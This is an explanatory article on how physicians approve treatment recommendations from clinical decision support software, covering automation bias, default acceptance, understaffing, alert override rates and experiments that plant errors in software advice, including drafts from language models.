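# Physician approval of treatment recommendations from clinical decision support: default acceptance, understaffing and automation bias

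## Clinical decision support, physician approval and automation bias

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians advice or information about a particular patient. Much of it runs inside the electronic health record, which holds the patient's history, test results and medicines, and where doctors also write their instructions. Some CDS also fills in the instruction, so the doctor only has to approve it.

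Suppose a family doctor finishes her last morning appointment with forty items in her queue and forty minutes until the afternoon clinic. The first item concerns a 74-year-old woman with symptoms of a bladder infection. The software has already filled in a prescription for nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for such infections, with the dose, duration and her usual pharmacy. One button signs and sends it. The prescription would be fine for most patients with these symptoms, but this woman's last blood test, two screens away, shows that her kidneys work at about a quarter of normal capacity. Too little of the drug would reach her bladder to treat the infection, and more of it would stay in her blood, where it can do harm.

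### What the doctor approves

The prefilled prescription is a treatment recommendation, meaning a CDS output that proposes a drug, dose, test, referral or care pathway for one patient. It becomes an order, meaning an instruction that a pharmacist, nurse or laboratory acts on, when a licensed clinician approves it. An override is when the clinician rejects or changes the recommendation, whether she discards the whole prescription or only shortens the course by two days.

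The default is what happens if the clinician changes nothing on the screen. In this example, the doctor still has to press a button, but the software set what the button would do before she opened the item. To choose another antibiotic, she would have to open a menu, search for the drug, enter a new dose and perhaps type a reason. Default acceptance is approving a recommendation because accepting it is the preset or easiest choice. A doctor can do this without particularly trusting the software. She may be tired, and choosing another drug takes more steps.

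The simplest clinical decision support systems apply fixed rules that people wrote in advance. For example, a rule may set when a diabetic patient should repeat the HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the past few months. The software recommends a repeat after six months if the last result was below 7%, and after three months if it was 7% or higher. A doctor can read that rule and decide whether it suits the patient. Machine-learning systems instead derive patterns from the data of past patients, for instance to estimate the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and many of them give no reason that a doctor could check.

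Language models, at the far end of the range, can read the notes and draft a whole plan, with a diagnosis, a prescription, blood tests, a referral and the message to the patient. One signature may then cover a dozen separate claims, any of which can be wrong even when the others are right and the text reads smoothly.

Designers of early clinical decision support (CDS) intended the software to make decisions for clinicians to carry out. Later systems were designed to offer suggestions, from which clinicians keep what is useful and discard the mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. This arrangement assumes that people review such output effectively and consistently, which AHRQ warns "does not always hold true".

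### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias is relying on automated advice instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. A person who does this shows the bias even when the advice is right. The bias does harm only when the software fails, which can happen in two ways.

If the doctor signs the nitrofurantoin prescription, she makes a commission error, meaning she follows wrong automated advice. The record held the kidney result she needed to catch the error, and verification (checking a recommendation against the record, a reference or the patient) would have led her to it.

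An omission error is missing a problem because the software did not point it out. Suppose the next patient has a chest infection and the doctor herself chooses amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. The software checks every prescription against the patient's allergy list and shows a warning when it finds a match. This patient once had a severe reaction to penicillin, but the only record of it is in a scanned hospital letter that the software cannot read. No warning appears, so the doctor assumes the drug is safe and signs the prescription. When the software drafts the plan, she can make both kinds of error in one click, by leaving in a wrong dose and by failing to notice that a necessary blood test is missing.

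AHRQ defines automation complacency as a tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, especially when they are highly reliable, and automation bias as over-reliance on them, particularly under time pressure or high workload. Some human-factors researchers would merge the two concepts, since both involve misplaced trust and a failure of attention, and in practice both often lead a doctor to approve the same recommendation. The distinction is still useful because the same remedy may not work for both. A reminder to look at the blood test might help a complacent doctor who never opens the kidney result, but it would not help one who opens it, sees the low figure, and decides that the software must have taken it into account.

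Accepting advice from a good tool is not in itself a bias. The Leeds Abdominal Pain System, which went into use at a Leeds hospital in 1971, reportedly reached the correct diagnosis in 91.8% of cases, against 79.6% for the clinicians. On those figures, a doctor who always deferred to the system would have been right more often than one who ignored it, though still wrong in about one case in twelve. The same reasoning applies to treatment recommendations. Reliance is justified when it matches how well the tool performs on the kind of case at hand, and when the doctor still assesses the case herself where the tool is weak or the stakes are high.

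Automation bias is hard to detect from approval rates alone. Suppose two doctors each review the same 100 recommendations, of which 95 are right and 5 are wrong. The first approves the 95 right ones and stops the 5 wrong ones. The second stops 5 of the right ones, out of habit or taste, and approves the rest, including all 5 wrong ones. Both have an approval rate (the share of all recommendations they approve) of 95%, but the first doctor's catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations they stop or correct) is 100% and the second's is zero.

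The second doctor's habit of rejecting good advice may have a separate cause, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to turn down advice from software that one would have accepted from a person. People often forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a colleague's, and after a first visible failure their trust drops sharply and recovers slowly. The evidence is mixed, though, and in some experiments people preferred the algorithm's advice to a human's. The same doctor can also trust the software too much in one area and too little in another, for example by approving dosing suggestions without checking them while dismissing anything it proposes about referrals. Making her more suspicious of the software in general would increase the number of overrides, but whether that would prevent more wrong treatment depends on which recommendations she overrides.

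### Control rooms and cockpits

The worry predates clinical AI and comes from industry. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist who worked on process control, argued that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with its human operator that designers had hoped to remove. Designers automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to watch the system and step in when it fails. Watching is tedious, and stepping in requires skills that the operator no longer practises because the machine does the daily work. The operator therefore needs more training than before, for interventions that are rare but very important.

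In discussing monitoring, Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance dating back to Mackworth in 1950. A later commentary with the same title, *Ironies of automation* (2020), reproduces her passage saying that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely abnormalities.

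The half-hour limit does not transfer directly to a doctor working through a queue, because each item is a different patient and requires her to do something. But the errors she needs to catch are also rare. If the software is right 99 times in 100, a doctor who gets through forty items a day will meet a wrong one about every two and a half days, with nothing on the screen to mark it. Her skills may also fade. AHRQ lists deskilling among its concerns and gives the example of a radiologist who gradually loses proficiency at reading scans unaided. A better tool therefore makes fewer errors, but quite possibly also makes the reviewer less able to find the ones that remain.

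The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied what people do when an automated cockpit aid is wrong or silent. They distinguished between commission and omission errors, a distinction that medical researchers later adopted. In one cockpit experiment from this research, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them did so. Yet in interviews the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such an alert, and would only reduce its power to idle.

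That gap between what the pilots said and what they did is the most useful result here for anyone who runs an approval step. Doctors may sincerely say that they always check the software's suggestions, but this is weak evidence that they do.

Cockpit studies differ on whether commission or omission errors are more common. Two found more commission errors, while another found an omission rate of 55% and no commission errors. The balance seems to depend heavily on the task and on which failures the experimenters stage. Having a second crew member in the cockpit did not reduce the bias, so requiring a second signature may not solve the problem in a clinic.

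Pilots in a simulator can also check the software more easily than doctors can. A pilot can compare an engine alert with other instruments on the same panel, while a family doctor has to look for contrary evidence two screens away or in a scanned letter. The cockpit figures therefore probably understate the bias among doctors, but medical studies are needed to measure it.

### Fewer clinicians than the work needs

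Understaffing means having too few clinicians for the workload, so that each decision gets less time. Because it depends on the ratio of clinicians to work, a clinic that keeps all its doctors while its queue doubles has become understaffed.

Most official figures on the shortage of health workers are projections. The newest global figures accompany the World Health Organization (WHO) report *National health workforce accounts* (2026), which is based on data that countries submit. WHO projects a shortage of 11.1 million health workers of all kinds by 2030, as Anews' *Nearly 1 in 4 doctors worldwide approaching retirement age* (2026) reported in September. WHO's *Health workforce* places most of the 2030 shortfall in low- and lower-middle-income countries. Data from 122 countries show that nearly a quarter of doctors are over 55, and WHO expects them to retire within ten years. In high-income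 countries, nearly a third of doctors are over 55.

Anews also reports that the number of health workers per 10,000 people rose 52%, from 44.8 in 2006 to 67.9 in 2025. A shortage can still exist because it is measured against a standard of need, and its size depends heavily on the standard chosen. The Straits Times' *WHO flags growing health workforce gap as doctors and patients age*, a Reuters story on the same WHO release, reports that 832,000 more workers would be enough to maintain the present ratio of staff to population. That is less than a tenth of WHO's headline figure of 11 million, which appears to assume a higher standard of care. WHO has also revised its projected shortage for 2030, from 18 million in its 2016 strategy to 10 million in 2022 and since then to 11 million.

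Two official or semi-official series project different physician shortages for the United States. AAMC's *Addressing the Physician Workforce Shortage* still relies on the March 2024 report by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), which projects a shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036. *The National Physician Shortage* (2025) gives the full range as 13,500 to 86,000. *State of the U.S. Health Care Workforce, 2025* (2025), published that December by the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), projects a shortage of 141,160 full-time-equivalent physicians in 2038, with worse gaps outside metropolitan areas. Thirteen months earlier, HRSA's *Physician Workforce* (2024) had projected a shortage of 187,130 for 2037. HRSA's model is a rough guide, since its projection fell by some 46,000 physicians between editions while the target date moved by only one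 year.

The current shortage is better documented. According to HRSA, about 92 million Americans lived in an area with an official shortage of primary care in December 2025. But that figure does not describe any particular clinic. Whoever runs an approval step needs to know how many recommendations arrive there in a day and how many minutes the doctors have for them. The example above of forty items in forty minutes is invented, and a clinic can replace it with its own numbers in an afternoon.

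The physician shortage is also one reason clinics buy this software, and the AAMC lists greater use of technology among its remedies for the shortage. AHRQ points out that health systems often introduce AI tools to reduce mental load, but that clinicians may have to review the output less carefully to get that benefit. A doctor who checks every recommendation from scratch saves little time, while one who approves them all unchecked saves the most but adds only a signature. Clinics that use such software fall somewhere between these extremes, usually without having measured where, which leaves open how often a doctor's approval actually prevents wrong treatment.

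## Tracing how a recommendation becomes an order

How easily a doctor can stop a wrong treatment depends partly on how the software presents it. A recommendation can reach her in at least five ways, which differ in what she can see, how much work it takes to refuse and what happens if she does nothing. Hospitals configure the same product differently, so the click counts below describe typical layouts. Anyone who runs an approval step would need to count the clicks on their own screens.

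### An alert that interrupts

An interrupting alert covers the doctor's work on screen until she responds. Suppose she prescribes ibuprofen for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software finds the pair in its database of drug interactions and shows an alert. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, these alerts describe the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often advise the prescriber to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop a drug.

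The physician can accept the advice with one click, which removes the ibuprofen, but she then has to find another painkiller. To refuse, she typically picks a reason from a short list, and the prescription goes ahead as she wrote it. If she leaves the alert unanswered, the prescription isn't sent. The alert may not show whether this patient has already taken both drugs together without trouble.

Other alerts suggest an order rather than warn against one. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial* describes an alert that recommends naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, for patients whom a machine-learning model rates as high-risk. Clicking "Accept" selects the order without signing it, and the researchers plan to count how often doctors delete it afterwards. Counting only clicks on "Accept" would overstate how many recommendations became orders.

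### An order set with items already ticked

An order set is a prepared list of the orders that patients with a given problem usually need. For pneumonia it might contain an antibiotic, oxygen, blood tests and an injection to prevent clots. The hospital decides in advance which orders start ticked. The doctor opens the set, looks down the list and signs once for everything ticked.

The physician can refuse the injection with one click, usually without giving a reason, but noticing that she should refuse it is harder. Whoever ticked that box did so months ago, without knowing that this patient has a bleeding ulcer. When she signs, she orders every item that is still ticked, and the patient doesn't get anything needed that was left unticked. The items a hospital ticks in advance can therefore change what its doctors prescribe.

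### A filled-in order awaiting signature

The nitrofurantoin prescription for the woman with weak kidneys is a single filled-in order. Electronic records software now also drafts such orders from the conversation in the consulting room. Oracle (2026) announced in February that its software could listen to a visit and draft prescriptions, laboratory tests, imaging and follow-up appointments for the doctor to review and approve. Epic released a similar feature that month, AI Charting, which drafts the note and queues up orders. *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (TechTarget, 2026) reported that seven organisations were using it at release. Epic's choices affect many doctors because it held more than 42% of the US acute-care hospital market in 2024, according to MedTech Dive.

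Suppose a doctor says, "Let's start you on lisinopril and check your kidneys in two weeks." She has chosen a blood-pressure drug, but a prescription also needs a dose. Oracle's software completes orders using the patient's earlier orders, the doctor's saved favourites and the organisation's preferences, and HLTH's *Oracle Health Clinical AI Agent Adds Automated Order Creation Features* (2026) reports that it proposes dosages this way. When she signs the order, she approves a dose she may never have considered. Her saved starting dose may suit most of her patients but be too high for one with poor kidney function.

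The kidney test could also be left off the list. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic*, a help page for a recording tool that works with Epic's records, describes the suggested orders as "memory aids" and tells doctors to speak clearly, with intent to place an order. If the doctor mumbles the second half of her sentence, the list may contain only the lisinopril, with no sign that a test is missing. If she then treats the list as complete, she makes an omission error by failing to order a test she had planned.

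The number of clicks needed to send an order varies. In Microsoft's *Manage orders*, the record matches each suggestion to one or more available orders and lists them, and the doctor places the one she wants. Microsoft leaves the final steps to each organisation's guidelines. In Microsoft's *Work with orders*, the doctor can copy the text of suggested orders into another program. "Copy all" takes one click before pasting, while copying a selection means ticking each order, opening a menu and choosing "Copy selected". Although this only copies text, a signing screen with the same layout would make it quicker to approve the whole list than part of it.

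Epic's vice president for research and development, Corey Miller, told MedTech Dive that providers must review suggested orders before placing them. Software can't ensure that a provider who clicks to approve an order has read it. Useful information may also be on a separate page. According to Oracle's release notes, *Medications and Orders 26.04.01*, the cost of a drafted prescription and the available alternatives appear on the order's details page. Oracle (2025) also lets users create orders on phones, where less fits on the screen.

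Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex written cases with AI tools. The clinicians tended to scan the output for a single confirming cue and move on, and they disliked nested screens. With only 12 clinicians and invented patients, the study can't establish how common this is in a clinic, though a doctor with a full queue has even less reason to open a details page.

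Deleting a filled-in order takes a click or two, while replacing it takes five or more. If nobody acts, the order stays unsigned and the patient's medication isn't ready at the pharmacy.

A doctor who signs these orders may be approving a record of her own decision rather than deferring to the software, but that is becoming less true. Miller told TechTarget that AI Charting was still "more of a passive scribe" and would become an active assistant. In August, Epic presented a tool that uses 320 million de-identified patient records to show doctors which treatments similar patients received, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). If a future version drafted orders from those comparisons, a doctor who signed them would be approving a choice she had not made.

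### A plan written by AI and queued for a doctor

Akido, a Los Angeles company, goes further with its software, ScopeAI. Fierce Healthcare's *Akido Labs, partners launch AI-powered street medicine program in Bay Area* describes visits in which a medical assistant or community health worker meets the patient and follows the software's prompts. ScopeAI listens, adapts its questions to the answers, and writes a report with a preliminary diagnosis, a treatment plan and a log justifying its decisions. A licensed provider reviews and approves every recommendation, and one provider can oversee a team of assistants.

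Accounts differ on when the physician reviews the plan. Web Summit's *Solving humanity’s healthcare crisis means turning to AI*, a summary of a conference demonstration, describes an Akido physician reviewing and changing the draft plan in real time. One provider overseeing several visits at once could hardly do that for all of them, so some plans would presumably have to wait. A doctor who reviews the plan during the visit can have the assistant ask the patient another question, but one who reviews it two hours later has to find the patient again, which may be difficult if the patient lives in an encampment.

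The report also limits what the physician can check. Suppose a patient says he stopped a medicine because it made him dizzy, and neither the software nor the assistant asks whether he fell. The log can show why the recommended treatment fits his answers, but she won't learn from it whether he fell. If one button approves the plan, she can accept it with a single click, but refusing it properly may require a phone call.

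Akido says its street teams can start patients on medication for opioid addiction within four hours of first contact, while an ordinary appointment might take days or weeks. Such medication substantially reduces deaths, so a doctor who holds back a plan to check it may be delaying treatment the patient urgently needs.

The company's co-founder, Prashant Samant, told Fierce Healthcare that the arrangement allows care "with a significantly higher level of capacity", and the article says that the street teams can handle thousands of patients. The Los Angeles programme serves 6,000. These capacity claims need some care because they omit the number of doctors, so the number of patients per doctor can't be calculated from them.

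By July 2026 the company had changed its emphasis: Akido (2026) promised "a real doctor spending more time with each patient" and claimed five times more face-to-face patient time per visit. The earlier and later accounts could both be true if the clinics and the street teams work differently, but they describe very different approval steps, since a doctor who sees the patient in person can check whether the plan fits. Akido also says that it tested ScopeAI against 203,000 clinical encounters, using its own framework. None of these figures measures how often its doctors correct a plan. Researchers have, however, compared the software's recommendations with the doctors' final ones at K Health, whose software also interviews patients before a doctor takes over.

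Epic may soon join Akido. Diaz reported in October that Epic is exploring AI agents for routine visits (*Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*, 2026).

### A batch of prescription renewals

A patient with stable high blood pressure needs the same prescription renewed every few months, and a busy practice receives many renewal requests a day. Software can check them against rules and present those that pass as one list, with a name, drug and dose on each line. If the screen allows it, the doctor selects the whole list and signs, so twenty renewals take two clicks.

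Refusing a drug takes the physician much longer than approving it. She has to untick it, open the record, decide what to do and tell the patient or pharmacy. Little on the list would prompt her to do this, because she or another clinician has already judged each drug suitable. The list doesn't show what has changed since then, such as worsening kidney function, a pregnancy or a new drug from a hospital specialist. If she leaves the list until tomorrow, a patient may run out of tablets.

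### The five routes side by side

| Route | What the doctor sees | What may be hidden | Actions to accept | Actions to refuse | Reason needed to refuse? | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert | The risk and the advice | Whether the patient already tolerates the drugs | One click, then more to choose a replacement | One or two clicks | Often | The doctor's own prescription stays unsent |
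| Order set with items ticked | A list with some boxes ticked | Why each box is ticked, and whether it suits this patient | One signature for all ticked items | One click per item before signing | Usually not | Nothing goes out until she signs |
| Filled-in order | Drug, dose, duration and pharmacy | Test results on other screens, and where the dose came from | One click | One or two to delete, five or more to replace | Sometimes | The order stays unsigned and the patient goes without |
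| AI plan in a queue | A report, a diagnosis, a plan and a justification | The patient, and any question that nobody asked | One click if a single button covers the plan | Several edits, perhaps a call to the patient | Depends on the clinic | Treatment waits |
| Batch of renewals | Names, drugs and doses | Changes since the last prescription | Two clicks for the whole batch | One to untick, then work in the record | Often, because someone has to tell the patient | Patients may run out |

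Accepting the software's advice is the quicker choice in every row except the alert, which warns against an order the doctor has already written.

### Why doctors override alerts and sign filled-in orders

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint that has not yet passed peer review, reviewed 44 studies and estimated an overall override rate of 79.8%. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

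Physicians seem to accept filled-in orders much more often, though the evidence is thinner. In Utah's pilot of AI-recommended renewals, physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations they reviewed, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For orders drafted from recorded visits, Oracle's announcement gives the hours saved but no approval rate. Epic and its customers monitor how many changes clinicians make to drafts, so a clinic that uses AI Charting can ask for its own figures.

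Doctors may override alerts and sign filled-in orders for the same reason, which is that these actions take the least work. Overriding an alert keeps a prescription they have already written, and signing a filled-in order saves them from writing one. Alternatively, many alerts may be irrelevant and most filled-in orders may be right, in which case doctors are mostly responding sensibly.

Overall override and approval rates can't show whether doctors are judging each case or always taking the quickest option, for the same reason that an approval rate can't show what share of errors doctors catch. If 8 in 100 alerts matter and 95 in 100 pre-filled orders are right, a perfect doctor would override 92 alerts and sign 95 orders, while a doctor who always took the quickest option would override all 100 alerts and sign all 100 orders.

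There is good evidence that many alerts are irrelevant. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that told hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines, but could fire before the pharmacists had finished their part. Another fired by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that doctors at a large academic centre received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and that reviewers later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved.

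Alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs provide a sharper test. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. When the patient had taken such a painkiller before, they accepted only 40%. Subtracting those cases leaves 949 alerts for other patients, of which clinicians accepted 96%. Such a large gap is hard to explain by effort alone, since the alert was about the same risk in both groups. Clinicians could plausibly discount a warning about a drug because the patient had tolerated it before. Effort may still contribute, because it is harder to persuade a patient to switch when they already rely on a painkiller.

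The same data weakly support the effort explanation. Clinicians accepted 57% of the alerts when the painkiller came from an order set and 63% of them otherwise (again by subtraction), so they may have been slightly more inclined to keep a drug that a prepared list had supplied. But the gap is small, and hospitals use order sets for particular kinds of patient, which could explain it.

But irrelevance can't explain every override. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across studies. A range this wide suggests that the studies differed in their alerts or in their criteria for judging overrides, but doctors in some hospitals were clearly dismissing warnings that mattered.

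The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert are limited evidence of what they did with its advice. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 interaction alerts. The most common reasons were "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%) and "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If those reasons are accurate, these doctors kept the drug but followed the rest of the advice, so the override rate exaggerates how much of it they rejected. But a doctor in a hurry can pick the same reasons just to close the alert.

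A blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease raises the same problem. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts and postponed another 182 to the next visit. For nearly nine in ten overrides, they chose a reason that said they would take a further step, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. A clinic can check whether doctors follow through by looking for the repeated measurement in a sample of records a few weeks later.

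The two explanations can also reinforce each other. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how repeated false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss the alerts that matter. This is usually called alert fatigue, in which excessive or irrelevant alerts lead people to dismiss alerts without properly considering them. Researchers rarely measure it directly. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

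Ray and colleagues also suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. If doctors are worn out, they should override all types at similarly high rates. In one study they discuss, the rates varied considerably by type. Interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides but not the most overrides overall, which suggests that doctors misjudge those alerts in particular, perhaps because of poor design. Cutting the number of alerts makes sense if doctors dismiss everything, but if they misread one important type, it could remove warnings they need, and showing the severity more clearly would be a better first step.

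## Estimating how often clinicians accept wrong advice

Researchers can measure how many wrong recommendations doctors stop by running a planted-error experiment. They prepare cases with known answers, insert mistakes into the software's advice on some of them, and count how many of those mistakes the participants stop. This gives a catch rate directly, which override and approval rates can't do. Because the answers are known in advance, nobody has to argue afterwards about who was right.

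### Why the experiment needs a group with no advice

A catch rate doesn't show how much harm the wrong advice did, since doctors also make mistakes without it. Suppose 100 doctors see the filled-in nitrofurantoin prescription for the woman with weak kidneys, and 60 sign it. Another 100 see the same patient with no recommendation, and 45 of them also prescribe nitrofurantoin because they never open her blood test either. The software's advice then explains only about 15 of the 60 wrong prescriptions.

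Some experiments compare wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Suppose another 100 doctors receive a recommendation for a suitable antibiotic, and only 10 of them prescribe nitrofurantoin. Wrong advice then seems to have caused 50 wrong prescriptions, but it caused only 15. The other 35 are errors that right advice prevented. Researchers could not separate these two effects without the doctors who worked alone.

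A cheaper method has each participant answer alone, then again after seeing the advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points compared with participants' first answers, and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may be harder to mislead than one who opens an order that the software has filled in, so this method probably understates the risk at an approval step.

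### Prescribing with alerts that fail

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, included conditions with no advice, right advice and wrong advice. They recruited 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees at Australian universities. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system, working from a short history and a list of medicines. Only one prescription on each list was dangerous for that patient, for instance because of its dose or an interaction with another drug. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

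In three of the nine cases, the software correctly showed an alert only for the dangerous prescription. In another three, it showed no alert for the dangerous prescription and a false alarm for a safe one. In the remaining three it checked nothing, and the researchers told the students so. Students could follow an alert or override it, and they could open a standard drug reference from the alert or the order screen. The instructions warned them that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check.

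The researchers counted an omission error when a student missed the dangerous prescription, and a commission error when a student left out a safe medicine that carried a false alarm. They also counted how often students left out comparable safe medicines without an alarm.

| Share of cases in which students... | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| missed the dangerous prescription | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
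| left out the safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

When the software failed to alert them, students missed 28.7 percentage points more of the dangerous prescriptions than they did without software. Comparing only correct with incorrect support would have given a gap of 69.5 points, more than twice as large. Most of the errors that students missed when the software failed were ones they would probably have missed without it.

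Students working alone rarely left out the safe medicine, so the software's false alarms caused nearly all the commission errors. Such advice can therefore lead a doctor to make a mistake she would never have made alone, which is the greater worry for someone who runs an approval step.

The experiment also supports keeping such software. Working alerts cut the share of missed errors by 40.8 percentage points. On these figures, if students relied on it to the same extent, software that flagged more than about 41% of dangerous prescriptions would still leave fewer of them missed than no software. This calculation ignores the safe medicines that students didn't prescribe because of false alarms. It also assumes that missing alerts alone caused the extra missed errors, but every case with a missing alert also contained a false alarm. Students who had just dealt with an alert may have thought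 the software had already found the problem.

Lyell and colleagues also report that incorrect support raised the total number of errors by 86.6%, from 320 to 597. Those totals seem to come from different numbers of cases (324 and 356), because the researchers excluded cases in which a planned interruption never happened. The rise per case is about 70%.

The interruptions were part of a test of workload. In one case of each kind, a dose calculation appeared on the screen and the student had to finish it before continuing. In another case of each kind, the patient's history was longer and the list contained eight medicines instead of three. Neither change significantly affected automation bias. When the software failed, students missed the dangerous prescription in 79.2% of simple cases, 79.3% of interrupted ones and 75.0% of complex ones. They acted on the false alarm in 69.2% of simple cases,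 59.5% of interrupted ones and 64.2% of complex ones.

This is weak evidence that workload is harmless. Students working alone missed about as many errors in the longer, complex cases (48.3%) as in the simple ones (45.8%), so the complex cases may not have been much harder. After an interruption, students still had the half-finished order on the screen and ample time to resume. These conditions don't resemble reviewing forty items in forty minutes, and later experiments have put more pressure on the reviewer.

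The interruptions appeared only when a student opened the drug reference, so the exclusions show how many students looked something up. When the software failed, 116 of 120 did, compared with 84 of 120 who had no decision support. Yet 79.3% of those 116 missed the dangerous prescription, and 59.5% left out the safe medicine even though the reference could have shown it was safe. Many presumably looked up the medicine the software flagged and never checked the others. Some may have read the right page without taking in what it meant, which human-factors researchers call "looking but not seeing". A clinic's records of doctors opening a reference therefore don't prove that they checked the recommendation.

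### Experience and training

Lyell's participants were students, and only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing. In *Automation bias in mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experienced specialists do better. Sánchez (2026) describes the design and results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

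| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups performed almost equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many images correctly as the inexperienced ones, but still got more than half wrong. A department that looked only at results on images with correct suggestions would have missed this difference.

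These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they can't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib and colleagues, 2026), as Sánchez reports, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Without the prompts, they found a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 39% with the prompts. The 32-point fall is close to the 28.7 points in the prescribing experiment, but it is only a rough estimate because the study used ten readers and deliberately difficult cases.

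The misleading effect also fell with experience among primary care doctors and medical students who diagnosed ear infections with a fictitious AI. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reports an index in which values above 1 mean that the AI pulled people towards the wrong diagnosis. Students scored 1.4, doctors with up to five years' experience 1.2, and those with at least eleven years 0.9. This offers clinics limited reassurance, because their most junior doctors may well be the ones reviewing the software's output.

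Teaching doctors about AI is another possible protection. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model, while the other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six cases. Using the advice was optional, and all the doctors could also use conventional resources.

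Three doctors who didn't know which version each participant had received then scored the participants' reasoning. They gave credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those offered the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). The top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group offered unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group offered flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

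The flawed advice probably lowered scores in the affected cases by more than the average suggests. The scores seem to cover all six cases, and for doctors in the flawed-advice group, three of those had no planted error. If the whole loss came from the other three, scores on them would have fallen by about 28 points. Some doctors also never saw the errors, since only about 70% in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

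Every doctor in the trial received advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from wrong advice. One earlier result suggests that this benefit was small. Goh and colleagues (2024), whose trial Sánchez also reviews, gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the GPT-4 language model scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. If ChatGPT helped the Pakistani doctors as little, most of the 14 points would be harm. But the two trials had different doctors, cases and scoring, and Goh's doctors may have ignored the kind of advice that Qazi's doctors used.

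The trial shows that a clinic can't assume its doctors will catch errors just because they have taken a training course. It doesn't show that training is useless, because every participant had taken the course, and doctors without it might have done even worse.

### Electrocardiograms and mistakes that nobody planted

For decades, computers have interpreted electrocardiograms (ECGs), the tracings of the heart's electrical activity. The machine prints its interpretation on the tracing, so a doctor can check it without opening another screen. This makes ECG interpretations easier to check than most treatment recommendations.

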